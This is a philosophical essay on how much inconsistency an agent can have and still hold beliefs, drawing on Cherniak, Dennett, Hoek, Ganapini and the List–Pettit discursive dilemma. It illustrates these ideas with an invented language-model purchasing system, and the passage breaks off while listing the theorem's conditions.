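# How much inconsistency an agent can carry: minimal rationality in collectives and language-model systems

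## What does it take to hold a belief or a goal, and what counts as an inconsistency?

Minimal rationality requires a believer to make some of the inferences its beliefs call for, remove some of the inconsistencies among those beliefs, and take some of the actions they make appropriate. Ideal rationality would require every such inference, correction and action. In *Minimal Rationality*, Christopher Cherniak (1981) argued for the weaker requirement because he thought other philosophers had described believers so perfect that no human could be one.

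Cherniak was writing about people. Philosophers have since asked the same question about groups such as courts and companies, and it now comes up for language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Developers give these programs long tasks, and sometimes have several work on one task with a shared record of their findings. Such a record can easily contain both a claim and its denial. Whether the system then believes both, believes neither, or has no beliefs at all depends on what a belief is.

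### Attitudes and agents

Philosophers class belief as a propositional attitude, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes as a stance or opinion about a proposition. A proposition is what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition, which a person can believe, doubt or hope for. Here, "attitude" covers only beliefs, goals and intentions, which are states that represent how things are or set what a system works towards. An agent is a system that acts on its goals in light of its beliefs.

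Christian List and Philip Pettit define an agent in *Group Agency* (2011), and *Beyond Personhood* (2024) quotes their definition in full. An agent has representational states, which depict how things are in its environment, and motivational states, which specify how it requires things to be. It can also process the two together, so that it intervenes in its environment when the environment doesn't match what its motivational states specify.

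Pettit's standard illustration of an agent is a small robot on a table top with some cylinders. The robot scans the table, and when it detects a cylinder lying on its side, it rolls over and sets the cylinder upright. Its readings of the cylinders' positions and orientations are its representational states, the built-in specification that cylinders stand upright is its motivational state, and its processing links the two to its wheels and arms. None of this requires language or consciousness. As *Beyond Personhood* observes, many AI systems readily meet this modest definition. A robot arm instructed to move a bowl to the sink has representational states in its network and its current camera image, a motivational state in the instruction, and the means to pick up the bowl.

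Pettit also requires a system to perform to a certain standard before its states count as attitudes, and he distinguishes three kinds of standard. The first relates attitudes to evidence, so the robot should change its representation of a cylinder when that cylinder falls in plain view. The second relates attitudes to each other, so the robot should not represent one cylinder as upright and fallen at the same time. The third relates attitudes to action, so the robot should roll towards the cylinder it represents as fallen and leave the others alone. The robot need not be flawless, and can still be an agent if it fumbles a cylinder near the edge of the table, but not if its movements bear no relation to where the cylinders lie.

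Inconsistency is a failure of the middle standard, attitude to attitude, but it usually leads to failures of the other standards too. If the robot represents a cylinder as both upright and fallen, its goal no longer determines whether it should move. This will rarely happen to the robot because it holds so few attitudes, but a system with thousands of stored claims, some of them general rules, has far more ways to become inconsistent.

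### Two ways of deciding whether a system has attitudes

Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, ties belief to prediction. He describes a strategy that people constantly use on each other. They treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predict that it will act to get what it wants. For Dennett, any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer in the fullest sense, a view known as interpretivism. Chess computers count as believers on this view, since the easiest way to predict that one won't capture a knight is to suppose it knows that it would lose a rook by doing so. Dennett recommends starting with the assumption that the system believes everything its beliefs imply and has no contradictory pairs of beliefs, then revising downward as the facts require. He does not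 address how far one can revise before the strategy stops working, and refers readers to Cherniak, among others.

The other approach is to look for internal states that function as beliefs and goals. Most philosophers who take it are functionalists, who hold that a state is a belief because of what typically causes it and what it typically causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the usual candidates for these causes and effects. Perception in good conditions produces belief. Reflection on accepted premises produces belief in what plainly follows from them. A belief that an action would bring about an outcome, combined with a desire for that outcome, produces an intention to act, and a belief tends to lead to sincere assertion. *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) sorts such conditions into input, output and internal role, and adds that a believer treats what it believes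 as a fixed point when it reasons about other things. Representationalists require something more specific, a stored item with the belief's content that the system retrieves when that content is relevant.

The two approaches overlap. Dennett counts as a functionalist on some readings, and List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, takes a position between them. He uses Dennett's test but treats predictive success as evidence of agency rather than what agency consists in, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive.

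Interpretivism and the inner-role approach treat contradictions differently. For an interpretivist, attributing both p and not-p to a system is close to self-defeating, because the attribution can't be used to predict what the system will do when p matters. On the inner-role approach, a system can have two states with opposite contents, each of which functions as a belief on different occasions. Whether a system can hold contradictory beliefs also depends on the format of its states. A store of sentences can contain both "the mountain is north of the river" and "the mountain is south of the river", but a single map can't show both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that those who think of belief as map-like may have to suppose several maps to allow for inconsistent beliefs.

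### A purchasing system

An invented example helps distinguish the kinds of inconsistency. A company uses a system of language models to vet its suppliers. The system has three subagents, each a language-model process with its own instructions and context (the text it works from). A fourth process, the coordinator, assigns tasks to the subagents and combines their results. All four read from and write to a shared store of claims about suppliers.

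The system follows one rule. It must approve a supplier if and only if the supplier's finances are sound (p), its security is adequate (q) and its deliveries are reliable (r). With a for "the company should approve this supplier", the rule is

a ↔ (p ∧ q ∧ r).

Under the rule, the system must exclude a supplier that fails on even one of the three counts, and it may not exclude a supplier that passes on all three.

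### Inconsistency, closure and explosion

An inconsistency is explicit when a system holds both p and not-p, such as "the finances are sound" and "the finances are not sound". It is tacit when a system holds claims that cannot all be true, although no two of them are direct opposites. For example, the purchasing system might accept p, q, r and the rule, but also accept that the company should not approve the supplier. Any four of these five claims can be true together, so a program that compared them two at a time would find no inconsistency.

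"Tacit" here describes the inconsistency, though the claims may all be written out. Mandelbaum and Ballarini explain another use of the word, in which a tacit belief is one that a person has never considered but could easily derive, such as the belief that Ronald McDonald was never president of the United States.

Deductive closure means believing everything that follows logically from what one believes. If someone's beliefs are closed and include p and q, they also include "p and q", "p or it is Tuesday", and so on. Cherniak points out that nobody can do this, since even a single belief has infinitely many consequences. Closure would also remove the difference between tacit and explicit inconsistency. A system that accepted p, q, r and the rule would also believe a, so its refusal to approve would explicitly contradict a. Inconsistencies can remain tacit only in systems that leave some inferences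 undrawn, as all actual systems do.

Explosion is the rule in classical logic that a contradiction entails every statement. To prove it, suppose p and not-p are both true, and let s be any sentence, such as "every supplier in the world is bankrupt".

1. From p it follows that p or s, since an "or" statement is true when one of its sides is.
2. Not-p rules out the first side.
3. So s.

In classical logic, two conflicting entries about one supplier's accounts entail that every supplier in the world is bankrupt, and also that none is.

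Explosion is a fact about entailment and doesn't by itself affect what any system infers. But if a believer's beliefs are closed under classical logic, one contradiction is enough to make it believe everything, including that it should approve each supplier and that it should not. Any two such believers would have the same beliefs, whatever they had seen or read, and those beliefs would support every action and its opposite. So a person or program that holds a contradiction and still behaves sensibly must either leave most consequences undrawn or reason with a logic weaker than classical logic. Cherniak's conditions take the first option, requiring only some of the useful inferences.

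### What does not count as a contradictory attitude

People use "inconsistent" loosely, including for several conditions that involve no contradictory attitudes. The simplest is a false belief. If the store contains p and the supplier is secretly insolvent, the system has made an error because a belief conflicts with the world, but everything in the store may still be consistent. Dennett adds that false beliefs usually arise from true ones. Someone may believe a falsehood because he correctly believes that Jones told him so and that Jones is clever. A subagent that trusts a forged balance sheet is in much the same position.

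A change of mind involves opposite beliefs at different times. Suppose a system accepts p on Monday, receives new accounts on Tuesday, then withdraws p and accepts not-p. This meets the standard for how attitudes should relate to evidence. If the system accepts not-p without withdrawing p, its store contains both sentences, but whether it holds both beliefs depends on how the coordinator and the subagents use them. If every process relies on the entry with the latest date, the old entry is only a record of what the system used to believe.

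Members of a collective can also disagree. One subagent may judge that the finances are sound while another judges that they are not. Each may be internally consistent, and the system as a whole may have no view yet, like a committee before its vote.

In the remaining case, the collective itself holds contradictory attitudes. The purchasing system would do so if it relied on p when placing orders with the supplier and on not-p when setting the terms of payment, with both claims in force at once. The contradiction would not come from an opinion the system has yet to count or from a later judgment replacing an earlier one.

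An agent's outputs are weak evidence that it meets that condition. Cherniak rejects the theory that an agent believes exactly the statements it would affirm, because the theory doesn't constrain which beliefs can go together. Under this theory, an agent could affirm any set of contradictions, draw no conclusions from them, and do nothing about them. The theory predicts which statements the agent will affirm and almost nothing else. Dennett makes a similar point with a story about a man in a bar who telephoned a biologist to settle a bet, asked whether rabbits were birds, and swore when he heard that they were not. Dennett doubts that one could credit the man with believing that rabbits are birds without knowing much more of the story.

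The gap between output and attitude may be even wider in language models. List reports the objection that a model can give inconsistent answers to different users or to differently worded prompts, so its answers may not reflect any stable inner state that functions as a belief. He does not think this settles the matter. He agrees with the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann that a model might well form such states because they help it predict text, and that whether it does is largely an empirical question. But if a model's conflicting answers show that it has no belief about p, they also show that it has no contradictory beliefs about p. Showing a real contradiction would require evidence that the model draws conclusions from both claims and acts on both.

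### Global and local thresholds

The global threshold is the least rationality a system needs to have any attitudes. The local threshold is the least consistency it needs on one subject to have a belief about it. A system can therefore lack a belief about one subject and still be a good agent on others.

Suppose the purchasing system asserts that a supplier's finances are sound, then that they are not, then that they are, with no new evidence in between. It also offers payment in advance in one message and asks for a guarantee in the next. The system may be best described as having no belief about those finances. Yet it may still record late deliveries correctly, apply the rule to other suppliers, and chase missing documents until they arrive. Attributing beliefs and goals to it still predicts most of what it does. It has fallen below the local threshold on the question of this supplier's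 finances but remains well above the global threshold.

Neither threshold has to be sharp. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes cases of in-between belief, in which a person has some of the dispositions that go with believing something but lacks others, so that neither "she believes it" nor "she doesn't" seems right. He thinks these cases favour his own view, that to believe something is to have enough of a typical pattern of dispositions, over the view that beliefs are stored representations. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, reject his account and dispute that these cases favour it. The leading interpretivists, Dennett and Donald Davidson, also allow for unclear cases, but for a different reason. They accept that two incompatible ways of attributing beliefs may do equally well, in which case there may be no fact about whether the subject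 really believes p.

The global threshold also seems to allow for degrees. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) ascribes agency to an AI system to the extent that it is useful to describe the system in terms of beliefs and goals. It gives the example of systems that pursue their goals competently in chess or Go but may be unable to act coherently in more general environments.

It is harder to say how many local failures add up to a global one, and a simple count would probably be misleading. A contradiction about one supplier's accounts spoils the decisions that depend on those accounts, whereas a single contradiction about the approval rule would affect every decision the purchasing system makes.

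## How little rationality can a believer have?

Cherniak's argument starts from how well people predict one another. In the Sherlock Holmes story "A Scandal in Bohemia", Holmes wants to find a photograph his opponent has hidden. He has Watson throw a smoke bomb into the room and shout "fire", then watches the opponent run in and take the photograph from its hiding place. Holmes predicts this without knowing anything about the opponent's nervous system. He assumes that the opponent wants to keep the photograph, believes that smoke means fire and that fire would destroy it, and will act on those attitudes.

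If having beliefs required no rationality, the opponent could believe that the photograph was about to burn, want to save it, and still be no more likely to fetch it than to do something unrelated. Attributing that belief and desire to the opponent would not help predict their behavior, and nothing they did could count as evidence against the attribution.

If having beliefs required ideal rationality, Holmes's opponent would have to take every action that the opponent's beliefs and desires made appropriate, and a single lapse of memory would show that the opponent had no beliefs. Every human has such lapses, because human memory and time are limited. Cherniak calls this the finitary predicament, and he thinks it would equally affect a creature that had the resources of the whole galaxy until the heat death of the universe. Under the ideal requirement, Holmes couldn't attribute beliefs to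 anyone, so he would again have nothing to predict from. Since people do predict each other by attributing beliefs, the requirement they use must lie between no rationality and ideal rationality.

The argument also bears on whether beliefs are real. If only perfect reasoners can have beliefs, then no statement about what a human believes is strictly true, and beliefs are at best useful fictions. Cherniak thinks this reasoning led Dennett, in his earlier work, to treat beliefs as little more than instruments for prediction. If belief requires only as much rationality as humans can achieve, it can be literally true that the opponent believed there was a fire.

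### Conditions on action, inference and consistency

Cherniak's basic condition is that an agent with a given set of beliefs and desires would attempt some, but not necessarily all, of the actions that are apparently appropriate. An action is apparently appropriate if, according to the agent's own beliefs, it would tend to satisfy the agent's desires. Holmes's opponent meets the condition by running for the photograph, even though there is no fire.

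Requiring only that an agent take some of the actions appropriate to its beliefs and desires would be too weak, because a creature that moved at random would eventually do something appropriate to any set of beliefs attributed to it. Cherniak therefore adds a requirement of "negative rationality", which is that the agent must also refrain from enough of the actions that its beliefs and desires make inappropriate. The conditions cover what the agent would do in other circumstances as well as what it has done, so a run of lucky movements doesn't satisfy them.

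To act on its beliefs, an agent must draw some conclusions from them. Suppose we credit a man with believing that it is raining, that the dam will break if it rains, and that he is standing below the dam and would drown if it broke. He doesn't want to die. If he never concludes that the dam will break, these beliefs can't lead him to flee, though he might walk away on a whim. If he failed in this way with all his supposed beliefs, they would never guide his actions, so they wouldn't be beliefs. A believer must therefore make some of the sound inferences that seem useful to it for choosing what to do.

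To satisfy this condition, a believer must pick some useful inferences to attempt and succeed in some of those attempts. Being good at logic isn't enough, because someone could start from p, deduce "p and p", then "p and p and p", and continue indefinitely without making an error or learning anything useful. A believer can't always pick inferences by further reasoning, because it would then have to reason about which reasoning to do, and so on without end. Cherniak supposes that learned habits and natural selection mostly determine which inferences a believer attempts.

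Pettit's robot, which sets fallen cylinders upright, is easy to predict but seems only to react to one cylinder at a time, so an agent may not need any deductive ability to be predictable. Cherniak, however, counts an appropriate action as an inference when the agent's beliefs and desires cause it in the right way. By acting, the agent concludes that the action is desirable, and a young child can do this without language. On this account, the robot makes an inference whenever it rolls towards a cylinder. This defends the lower limit on rationality, but partly by definition, since any agent that acts on its attitudes then counts as making inferences. The dam case gives a better reason to require more than this, because the man must combine two beliefs before he has any reason to run.

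The last condition is that the agent would eliminate some, though not necessarily all, of any inconsistencies that arose among its beliefs. If the purchasing system could hold any number of contradictions, someone who knew that it accepted "the finances are sound" would have no reason to expect it to place an order, because it might also accept the opposite and act on that. Forbidding only explicit contradictions wouldn't make the system more predictable, because on every subject it could still accept p, accept that p implies q, and accept not-q.

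Cherniak presents these as necessary conditions for having beliefs, and leaves open whether a system that met them would need any further logical ability.

### Why full consistency is out of reach

Cherniak argues that people attribute beliefs to each other without requiring the believer to eliminate every inconsistency, as an ideal believer would. If they did require this, he says, they could not attribute beliefs to anyone. He adds that a person who tried to meet the requirement would usually be irrational, because almost everyone has more pressing things to do than check all their beliefs against each other.

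Even very careful people would fail a requirement to draw every useful inference from their beliefs. A creature that could meet it would find most of mathematics trivial. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, holds that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. When Cherniak wrote, many people had wanted all their lives to know whether it followed from the accepted axioms of number theory, and nobody concluded from their failure to find out that they didn't believe the axioms.

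Economists sometimes defend the assumption of ideal choice by comparing it to the ideal gas laws, which describe real gases only approximately. Cherniak thinks that for many decisions a better comparison is phlogiston, the substance that early chemists wrongly thought burning things released. If the best choice depends on proving a theorem as hard as Goldbach's conjecture, people do no better than chance, so the ideal doesn't describe them even approximately. *Idealisation, naturalism, and rationality* (1994) examines his arguments using a related distinction between idealisations that only simplify quantities, which can later be undone, and idealisations that are irreversible.

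In a 1986 book with the same title as his 1981 paper, Cherniak quantified how hard it is to check for consistency. One way to check a set of statements is with a truth table, which lists every combination of truth and falsity for the basic propositions in those statements. The set is consistent if all the statements are true on at least one line. Each further proposition doubles the number of lines, so n propositions need 2ⁿ. The purchasing system's claims about one supplier involve four propositions (p, q, r and a), so 16 lines are enough.

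Cherniak imagined a computer that checks each line in the time light takes to cross a proton, and that has twenty billion years to run, then an accepted estimate of the age of the universe. He concluded that 138 logically independent propositions would be too many for it. The arithmetic supports him:

- Light travels at about 3 × 10⁸ metres per second. If a proton is 10⁻¹⁵ metres across, light crosses it in about 3.3 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds.
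- Twenty billion years is about 6.3 × 10¹⁷ seconds.
- The computer can therefore check about 6.3 × 10¹⁷ ÷ 3.3 × 10⁻²⁴ ≈ 1.9 × 10⁴¹ lines.
- A table for 137 propositions has 2¹³⁷ ≈ 1.7 × 10⁴¹ lines, and a table for 138 has 2¹³⁸ ≈ 3.5 × 10⁴¹.

The computer would just finish the table for 137 propositions in time, taking about 18 billion years, but 138 would take about 37 billion. With current values (a proton about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres across and a universe 13.8 billion years old), even 136 propositions are too many. A computer a million times as fast could handle only about 20 more propositions.

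This estimate applies to truth tables, which are often a wasteful way to check for consistency. Suppose the purchasing system has claims about 50 suppliers, with four propositions for each. One table for all 200 propositions would need 2²⁰⁰ lines. But if no claim about one supplier bears on another, 50 separate tables of 16 lines are enough, for a total of 800 lines. Separate tables would not be enough if a rule connected the suppliers, such as a cap on how many the company may approve.

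No one knows a method for checking consistency that is fast in every case. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. Checking consistency in the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not" is among the hardest problems in NP, so a method that was always fast would prove that P and NP are the same. Most computer scientists expect that they differ, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists the question as open. Logicians proved in 1936 that no procedure can settle every case for languages that also have "all" and "some", however long it runs.

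### What could fix a standard below perfection?

Dennett asked what would guide the choice of a minimum standard of rationality lower than perfection, which at least isn't an arbitrary place to stop. Why should believers have to accept one set of consequences of their beliefs and not a slightly larger one? Would the set be the same for all earthlings, or different for ten-year-old girls?

Cherniak answers that how much rationality a believer needs is determined by that particular believer's psychology. People already have a rough theory of which inferences others find easy, and they expect others to make those. Most people who accept "if p then q" can see that if q is false, p is false too. Far fewer would see that "if everything is F, then everything is G" follows from "there is something such that, if it is F, everything is G". Missing the harder inference is therefore much weaker evidence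 that someone lacks the belief it starts from than missing the easier one.

Dennett claims that the more irrational something turns out to be, the weaker the grounds for attributing any beliefs to it. Cherniak replies that some failures of rationality don't weaken those grounds at all. Failing to make an inference that would take a human longer than the universe will last is no evidence that a person lacks beliefs, provided the person makes enough of the easier inferences.

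The difficulty of an inference also depends on what a person has in mind at the time. Suppose someone is thinking both that his trumpet playing always angers his landlord and that he is playing the trumpet now. It would be very strange for him not to conclude that his landlord is about to be angry. If he hasn't brought the two thoughts together, missing the conclusion is an ordinary oversight. So to know which inferences to expect, one also needs a theory of memory.

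### Beliefs in use and dormant beliefs

*Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory* (Cherniak 1983) takes its theory of memory from the psychology of its day, which divided human memory into a small active part and a large dormant part. Active memory holds about six items, such as unrelated words, and loses them within half a minute unless the person repeats them. Dormant memory has no practical size limit. A dormant belief can't serve as a premise or affect what the person does until they recall it into active memory.

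Cherniak uses this division to explain obvious mistakes. In one example, Jones proves that a = b at one stage of a long derivation and that b = c at another. Later he wonders whether a = c and can't work it out. He still believes both results, but he isn't thinking of them together. In another, Smith holds a lit match near a petrol tank to see whether the tank is empty. He knows that flames ignite petrol and that his match has a flame, but he is looking for light and hasn't thought of the match as a way of starting fires.

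A defender of ideal rationality could say that Smith briefly stops believing the match has a flame. Cherniak replies that Smith would then have to change his mind every time he acted on the belief and every time he forgot to. If we instead explain the lapse as a failure of recall, Smith can have one lasting belief, and we can also predict when he is likely to overlook it.

This division leads to a stricter standard for active beliefs than for dormant ones. People readily accept that Jones failed to combine two dormant beliefs. But if he had both in mind and still claimed not to see that a = c, they would suspect that he was insincere or hadn't understood the question. Cherniak argues that the stricter standard applies to any creature, human or not, whose dormant beliefs don't interact. Contradictions accumulate unnoticed among those beliefs, and the creature can find and remove them only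 among its active beliefs. If it did no better with its active beliefs, contradictions would build up until it was no longer minimally rational.

A creature with a large memory also has to recall the right beliefs at the right time, and it can't search through everything whenever it makes a decision. Cherniak concludes that it must group its beliefs by subject and search only the groups that seem relevant, so it will tend to miss contradictions between groups. He gives an example from microbiology. For at least a decade before Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that moulds cause clear spots in bacterial cultures, and that a clear spot means no bacteria are growing there. They seem to have remembered the spots as a practical nuisance in the laboratory and the lack of growth as a matter of theory, and they didn't consider that moulds might release something that stops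 bacteria from growing.

If a creature's beliefs weren't grouped in memory, it would recall them too poorly to act sensibly. If they were split into a great many small, isolated groups, they would break up into unrelated pieces, and a few large, isolated groups might look like several believers in one body. Beliefs that the creature needs to use together must also be grouped together, since they are of little use if it rarely recalls them together. Cherniak claims that some separation is necessary, and with it some inconsistency, but not that human memory strikes the best balance.

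Cherniak also describes an inconsistency that a believer has no good reason to remove. Most people would accept that some of their beliefs are false, and they are almost certainly right. Yet adding this belief to the others guarantees that they can't all be true. The addition would be absurd for someone whose only other belief was p, much like believing p and not-p. But he thinks it is reasonable for a person with a vast number of beliefs, because those beliefs are very likely to be inconsistent already and the new one is very likely to be true.

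### A vague minimum, lower than what a believer ought to do

Even with both theories, the minimum is vague. Cherniak requires a believer to make some of the useful inferences but doesn't specify which. He leaves open whether there is a core of obvious inferences that every believer must make. Outside any such core, a believer may fail to make any particular inference, or several, but not all of them. In practice, people use the condition to judge what someone will probably do.

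Cherniak thinks the condition is useful even though it is vague. If someone is about to sit on an antique chair, telling him that it is fragile is enough to stop him. That warning requires much less evidence than a precise figure for the load the chair can bear, which would take too long to work out. A claim that someone believes the chair is fragile can also be useful despite being vague.

Having beliefs also takes less rationality than people expect when they criticise each other's reasoning. Cherniak holds that a believer ought to make all the sound inferences that are feasible for it and seem useful, and no others. Someone who deduces trivialities while a dam is about to break reasons badly, even if every step is valid. But people often fall short of this standard and still have beliefs. A mathematician may prove that p implies q, prove p, and use both results without noticing that q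 is what she needs to finish another proof. She still believes p, even though she ought to have noticed.

The standards fit inside one another, from the most demanding to the least:

| Standard | Inferences the believer must make | Can a human meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive closure | Every sound inference from its beliefs | No, there are infinitely many |
| Ideal rationality | Every sound inference that seems useful | No, some are practically impossible |
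| What a believer ought to do | Every sound inference that seems useful and is feasible | Sometimes, though people often fall short |
| Minimum for having beliefs | Some of these, with more expected from active beliefs | Yes |
| No requirement | None | Yes, but attributing beliefs then predicts nothing |

If we confuse the bottom of this scale with the middle, we will conclude that people who reason badly don't really believe what they say. Cherniak finds this confusion in both Dennett and Davidson.

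### Davidson's coherent background

Davidson held that anyone who attributes attitudes to a person is committed to finding "a large degree of rationality and consistency" in them. This sounds compatible with minimal rationality, since it doesn't require perfection. But Davidson also doubted that anything could clearly convince us that a man preferred a to b, b to c, and c to a at the same time. He thought attributing preferences makes sense only against a background of coherent attitudes.

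Cherniak objects that this amounts to demanding perfectly consistent preferences, and that people often have circular ones. For example, a purchasing manager might compare suppliers two at a time. She prefers the first to the second because it is cheaper, the second to the third because its security is better, and the third to the first because it delivers on time. She thinks of a different consideration in each comparison and never looks at all three suppliers together.

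One can accept Davidson's point about the background and still reject his doubt about circular preferences. We can make sense of the manager's circular preferences because so much else about her is coherent: she knows what the suppliers sell, wants the parts to arrive, and would probably revise her ranking if someone pointed out the circle. If all her attitudes were this inconsistent, nobody could work out what she preferred. Davidson's point therefore supports a global threshold, requiring a good deal of coherence overall but not perfect coherence on each subject. *Rationality and Charity* (1983) reaches a similar conclusion about principles of charity, which tell interpreters to avoid finding people irrational. It distinguishes five strengths of principle, from advice to be cautious about attributing irrationality to a complete ban on doing so, and argues that the stronger ones are likely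 to block understanding of human behaviour.

### A sharper boundary

Hoek (2024), in *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions*, tries to replace the vague minimum with an exact one. He requires people to believe the direct consequences of what they believe, and counts an inference as direct only if it takes no effort. For example, someone who believes that tigers and zebras are striped must also believe that tigers are striped. A chain of such inferences takes no effort either, however long it is. If direct inferences only had to be easy, a long enough chain of them could lead to a very remote conclusion, and the requirement could turn back into deductive closure.

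Hoek treats beliefs as answers to questions in order to decide which inferences are effortless. A question divides up the ways the world might be, and it is part of a larger question if every complete answer to the larger one also answers it. "What month is it?" is part of "What date is it?", so someone who believes it is 13 March must also believe it is March. A person's beliefs about a question must match their beliefs about each of its parts. For example, someone with views on how old Alice and Bob are, and on how old Bob and Carmen are, must give Bob the same age both times. The only other requirement is that nobody believes an answer that rules out every possibility.

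On this account, whether the purchasing system's beliefs are acceptable depends on which questions it has asked. It accepts p, q, r, the approval rule, and not-a. Suppose the rule is part of its answer to "Which of p, q, r and a are true?" This question has 16 possible complete answers, one for each line of the truth table, and questions such as "Is p true?" are parts of it. Because the system accepts p, q and r, its view on the larger question must include all three, and with the rule they entail a. But it also accepts not-a, so no complete answer is left and it violates Hoek's requirements. If it has only asked "Is the rule in force?", it can hold all five beliefs, because a yes or no to that question doesn't settle whether p is true, and so the smaller questions aren't parts of it.

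Hoek offers a principled reason why some tacit inconsistencies are tolerable and others aren't. He also rejects theories that split a person's beliefs into isolated fragments, because someone could then believe p in one fragment and not-p in another, and we could no longer infer what a person doesn't believe from what they do believe. But his sharp line separates minimally rational beliefs from irrational ones, whereas Cherniak's vague line is meant to separate believers from things with no beliefs. Hoek expects ordinary adults to be minimally rational for the most part, which suggests that someone who crosses his line once is still a believer. Cherniak's line still has no exact version.

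*Idle Questions*, by Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal, also criticises the account on its own terms. It discusses the version in Hoek's *Questions in Action* (2022), where the questions a choice raises determine which beliefs guide it, and argues that this version still credits people with too much logical knowledge and ties belief to action too rigidly. Big questions could demand a lot of a believer. "Which of these 138 propositions are true?" has 2¹³⁸ possible answers, and anyone with a view on it would need matching views on every part. Hoek allows that limited computing power prevents people from asking such big questions. But then, as with Cherniak's account, one has to know what a particular believer can manage.

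### How a believer reacts to a conflict

In *Belief's Minimal Rationality*, Ganapini defines the minimum rationality required for belief by how someone responds to noticing a conflict among their beliefs. She borrows an example from the philosopher David Lewis, who once believed that a certain street ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He could hold all three beliefs as long as he didn't consider them together, but it would be very surprising if he had noticed the conflict and been content to leave it. She argues that an attitude is a belief only if detecting a conflict prompts an effort to restore coherence, and that a clear failure to restore it causes distress.

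Ganapini aims to separate beliefs from imagination, working assumptions and similar attitudes. Requiring beliefs to be mostly rational would exclude too many of them, while counting whatever people sincerely assert as belief would include too many other attitudes, because people can be wrong about what they believe. A lawyer may accept for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent, even if she privately thinks otherwise, and the conflict needn't trouble her. Ganapini also discusses Andrew, who says that failing to look each other in the eye during a toast brings seven years of bad sex. He knows that this is false and feels little pressure to give it up, so Ganapini concludes that he doesn't believe it.

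Restoring coherence doesn't always make a believer more accurate. Ganapini cites research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their attitudes conflict with each other or with their actions. People reduce this discomfort by changing their minds, but also by avoiding unwelcome evidence, playing it down, or becoming more certain of what they already thought. All of these responses count as signs of belief in her sense because they remove the felt conflict.

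Ganapini notes that Cherniak means something slightly different by minimal rationality than she does. He asks whether a whole set of attitudes is rational enough to predict what someone will do, while she asks whether a single attitude reacts to conflict as beliefs do. Her test applies only to contradictions a person has noticed, so it can't show how many unnoticed ones they can carry. By her test, someone who is trying to resolve a contradiction they have noticed looks much more like a believer than someone who has noticed it and doesn't care, even if both hold the same two claims.

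Ganapini argues in *A Minimalist Threshold for Epistemically Irrational Beliefs* that human beliefs always keep some minimal rationality, however badly they fit the evidence. Her claim is about human psychology, and distress may be a poor sign of belief in other creatures or in machines. The response to conflict is easier to extend to them, since she allows that an automatic process could produce it without complex thought.

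### Systems whose abilities are unknown

Cherniak's answer to Dennett works for humans because people know roughly what other people find easy. Cherniak warns against assuming that an inference obvious to an observer is also obvious to the creature observed, and says that his model of memory doesn't fit every possible rational agent. So his theory doesn't set a minimum level of rationality for a system like the purchasing system. Someone would have to find out which inferences that system makes reliably, and the order of difficulty might be quite different from the human one.

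In a language-model system, the text that a subagent is working from resembles active memory and the shared store resembles dormant memory, but the comparison may not hold in detail. A program might read every claim in the store before each decision, which no human could do with their own memory. Forgetfulness would then be a poor excuse for missing a contradiction. The difficulty of finding the contradiction might still be a good excuse, because although a program can read 200 claims quickly, checking every combination of them may be impossible.

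A particular failure is hard to interpret without independent evidence about these abilities. Suppose the system accepts p, q, r and the rule but doesn't conclude that the company should approve the supplier. It may still believe all four claims but have been unable to make the inference, or not have had them all in use at once. Or it may have stored the rule as a sentence without ever believing it. An observer who could always choose the kindest explanation would never have to conclude that the system lacked a belief. To rule out some of these explanations, the observer would have to present the four claims together, test whether the system can make the same inference about other subjects, and check whether its orders change when the rule does.

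## How can consistent members produce an inconsistent collective?

A single believer becomes inconsistent because it forgets something or can't make an inference. A collective can become inconsistent because of how it combines its members' judgments, even if none of them makes such a mistake.

Suppose the three subagents in the purchasing system assess the same supplier, and the coordinator records whatever most of them accept. All three accept the approval rule, a ↔ (p ∧ q ∧ r). Each accepts that the supplier passes two of the three tests, but they disagree about which test it fails.

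| | Finances sound (p) | Security adequate (q) | Deliveries reliable (r) | Approve (a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subagent 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Subagent 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Subagent 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each subagent's judgments are consistent, but the majority's judgments are not. The coordinator has recorded p, q, r, the rule and not-a, which cannot all be true. This happens because a different pair of subagents forms the majority on each test, and no subagent belongs to all three pairs.

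The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager pointed out this problem in 1986, in courts where several judges vote on a case. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, treat it as a general difficulty for groups that act on reasons. It is now usually called the discursive dilemma. One of their examples is a company whose employees must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will buy it if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. The votes can match those in the table, so that most employees accept each reason for buying the guard but nobody wants to buy it.

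The dilemma also arises when any one reason would be enough. Suppose the purchasing system must suspend any supplier that is insolvent or fraudulent. One subagent thinks a supplier is only insolvent, another thinks it is only fraudulent, and the third thinks it is neither. A majority then votes to suspend the supplier, although a majority also rejects each ground for doing so.

### The List–Pettit theorem

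Majority voting is only one way to combine judgments, but List and Pettit proved that a whole class of procedures has the same problem. Their theorem is about yes-or-no judgments, not degrees of confidence. It assumes that each member's judgments are complete (for every proposition on the agenda, the member accepts either it or its negation), consistent and deductively closed. "Consistent" here excludes only explicit inconsistency, but closure excludes the tacit kind too. The theorem places four conditions on a procedure:

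- *Universal domain*: it gives a result for every possible combination of such judgments.
- *Anonymity*: the result stays the same if members swap their judgments with each other.
- *Systematicity*: the collective judgment on a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and depends on them in the same way for every proposition.
- *Rational results*: the collective judgments are also complete, consistent and deductively closed.

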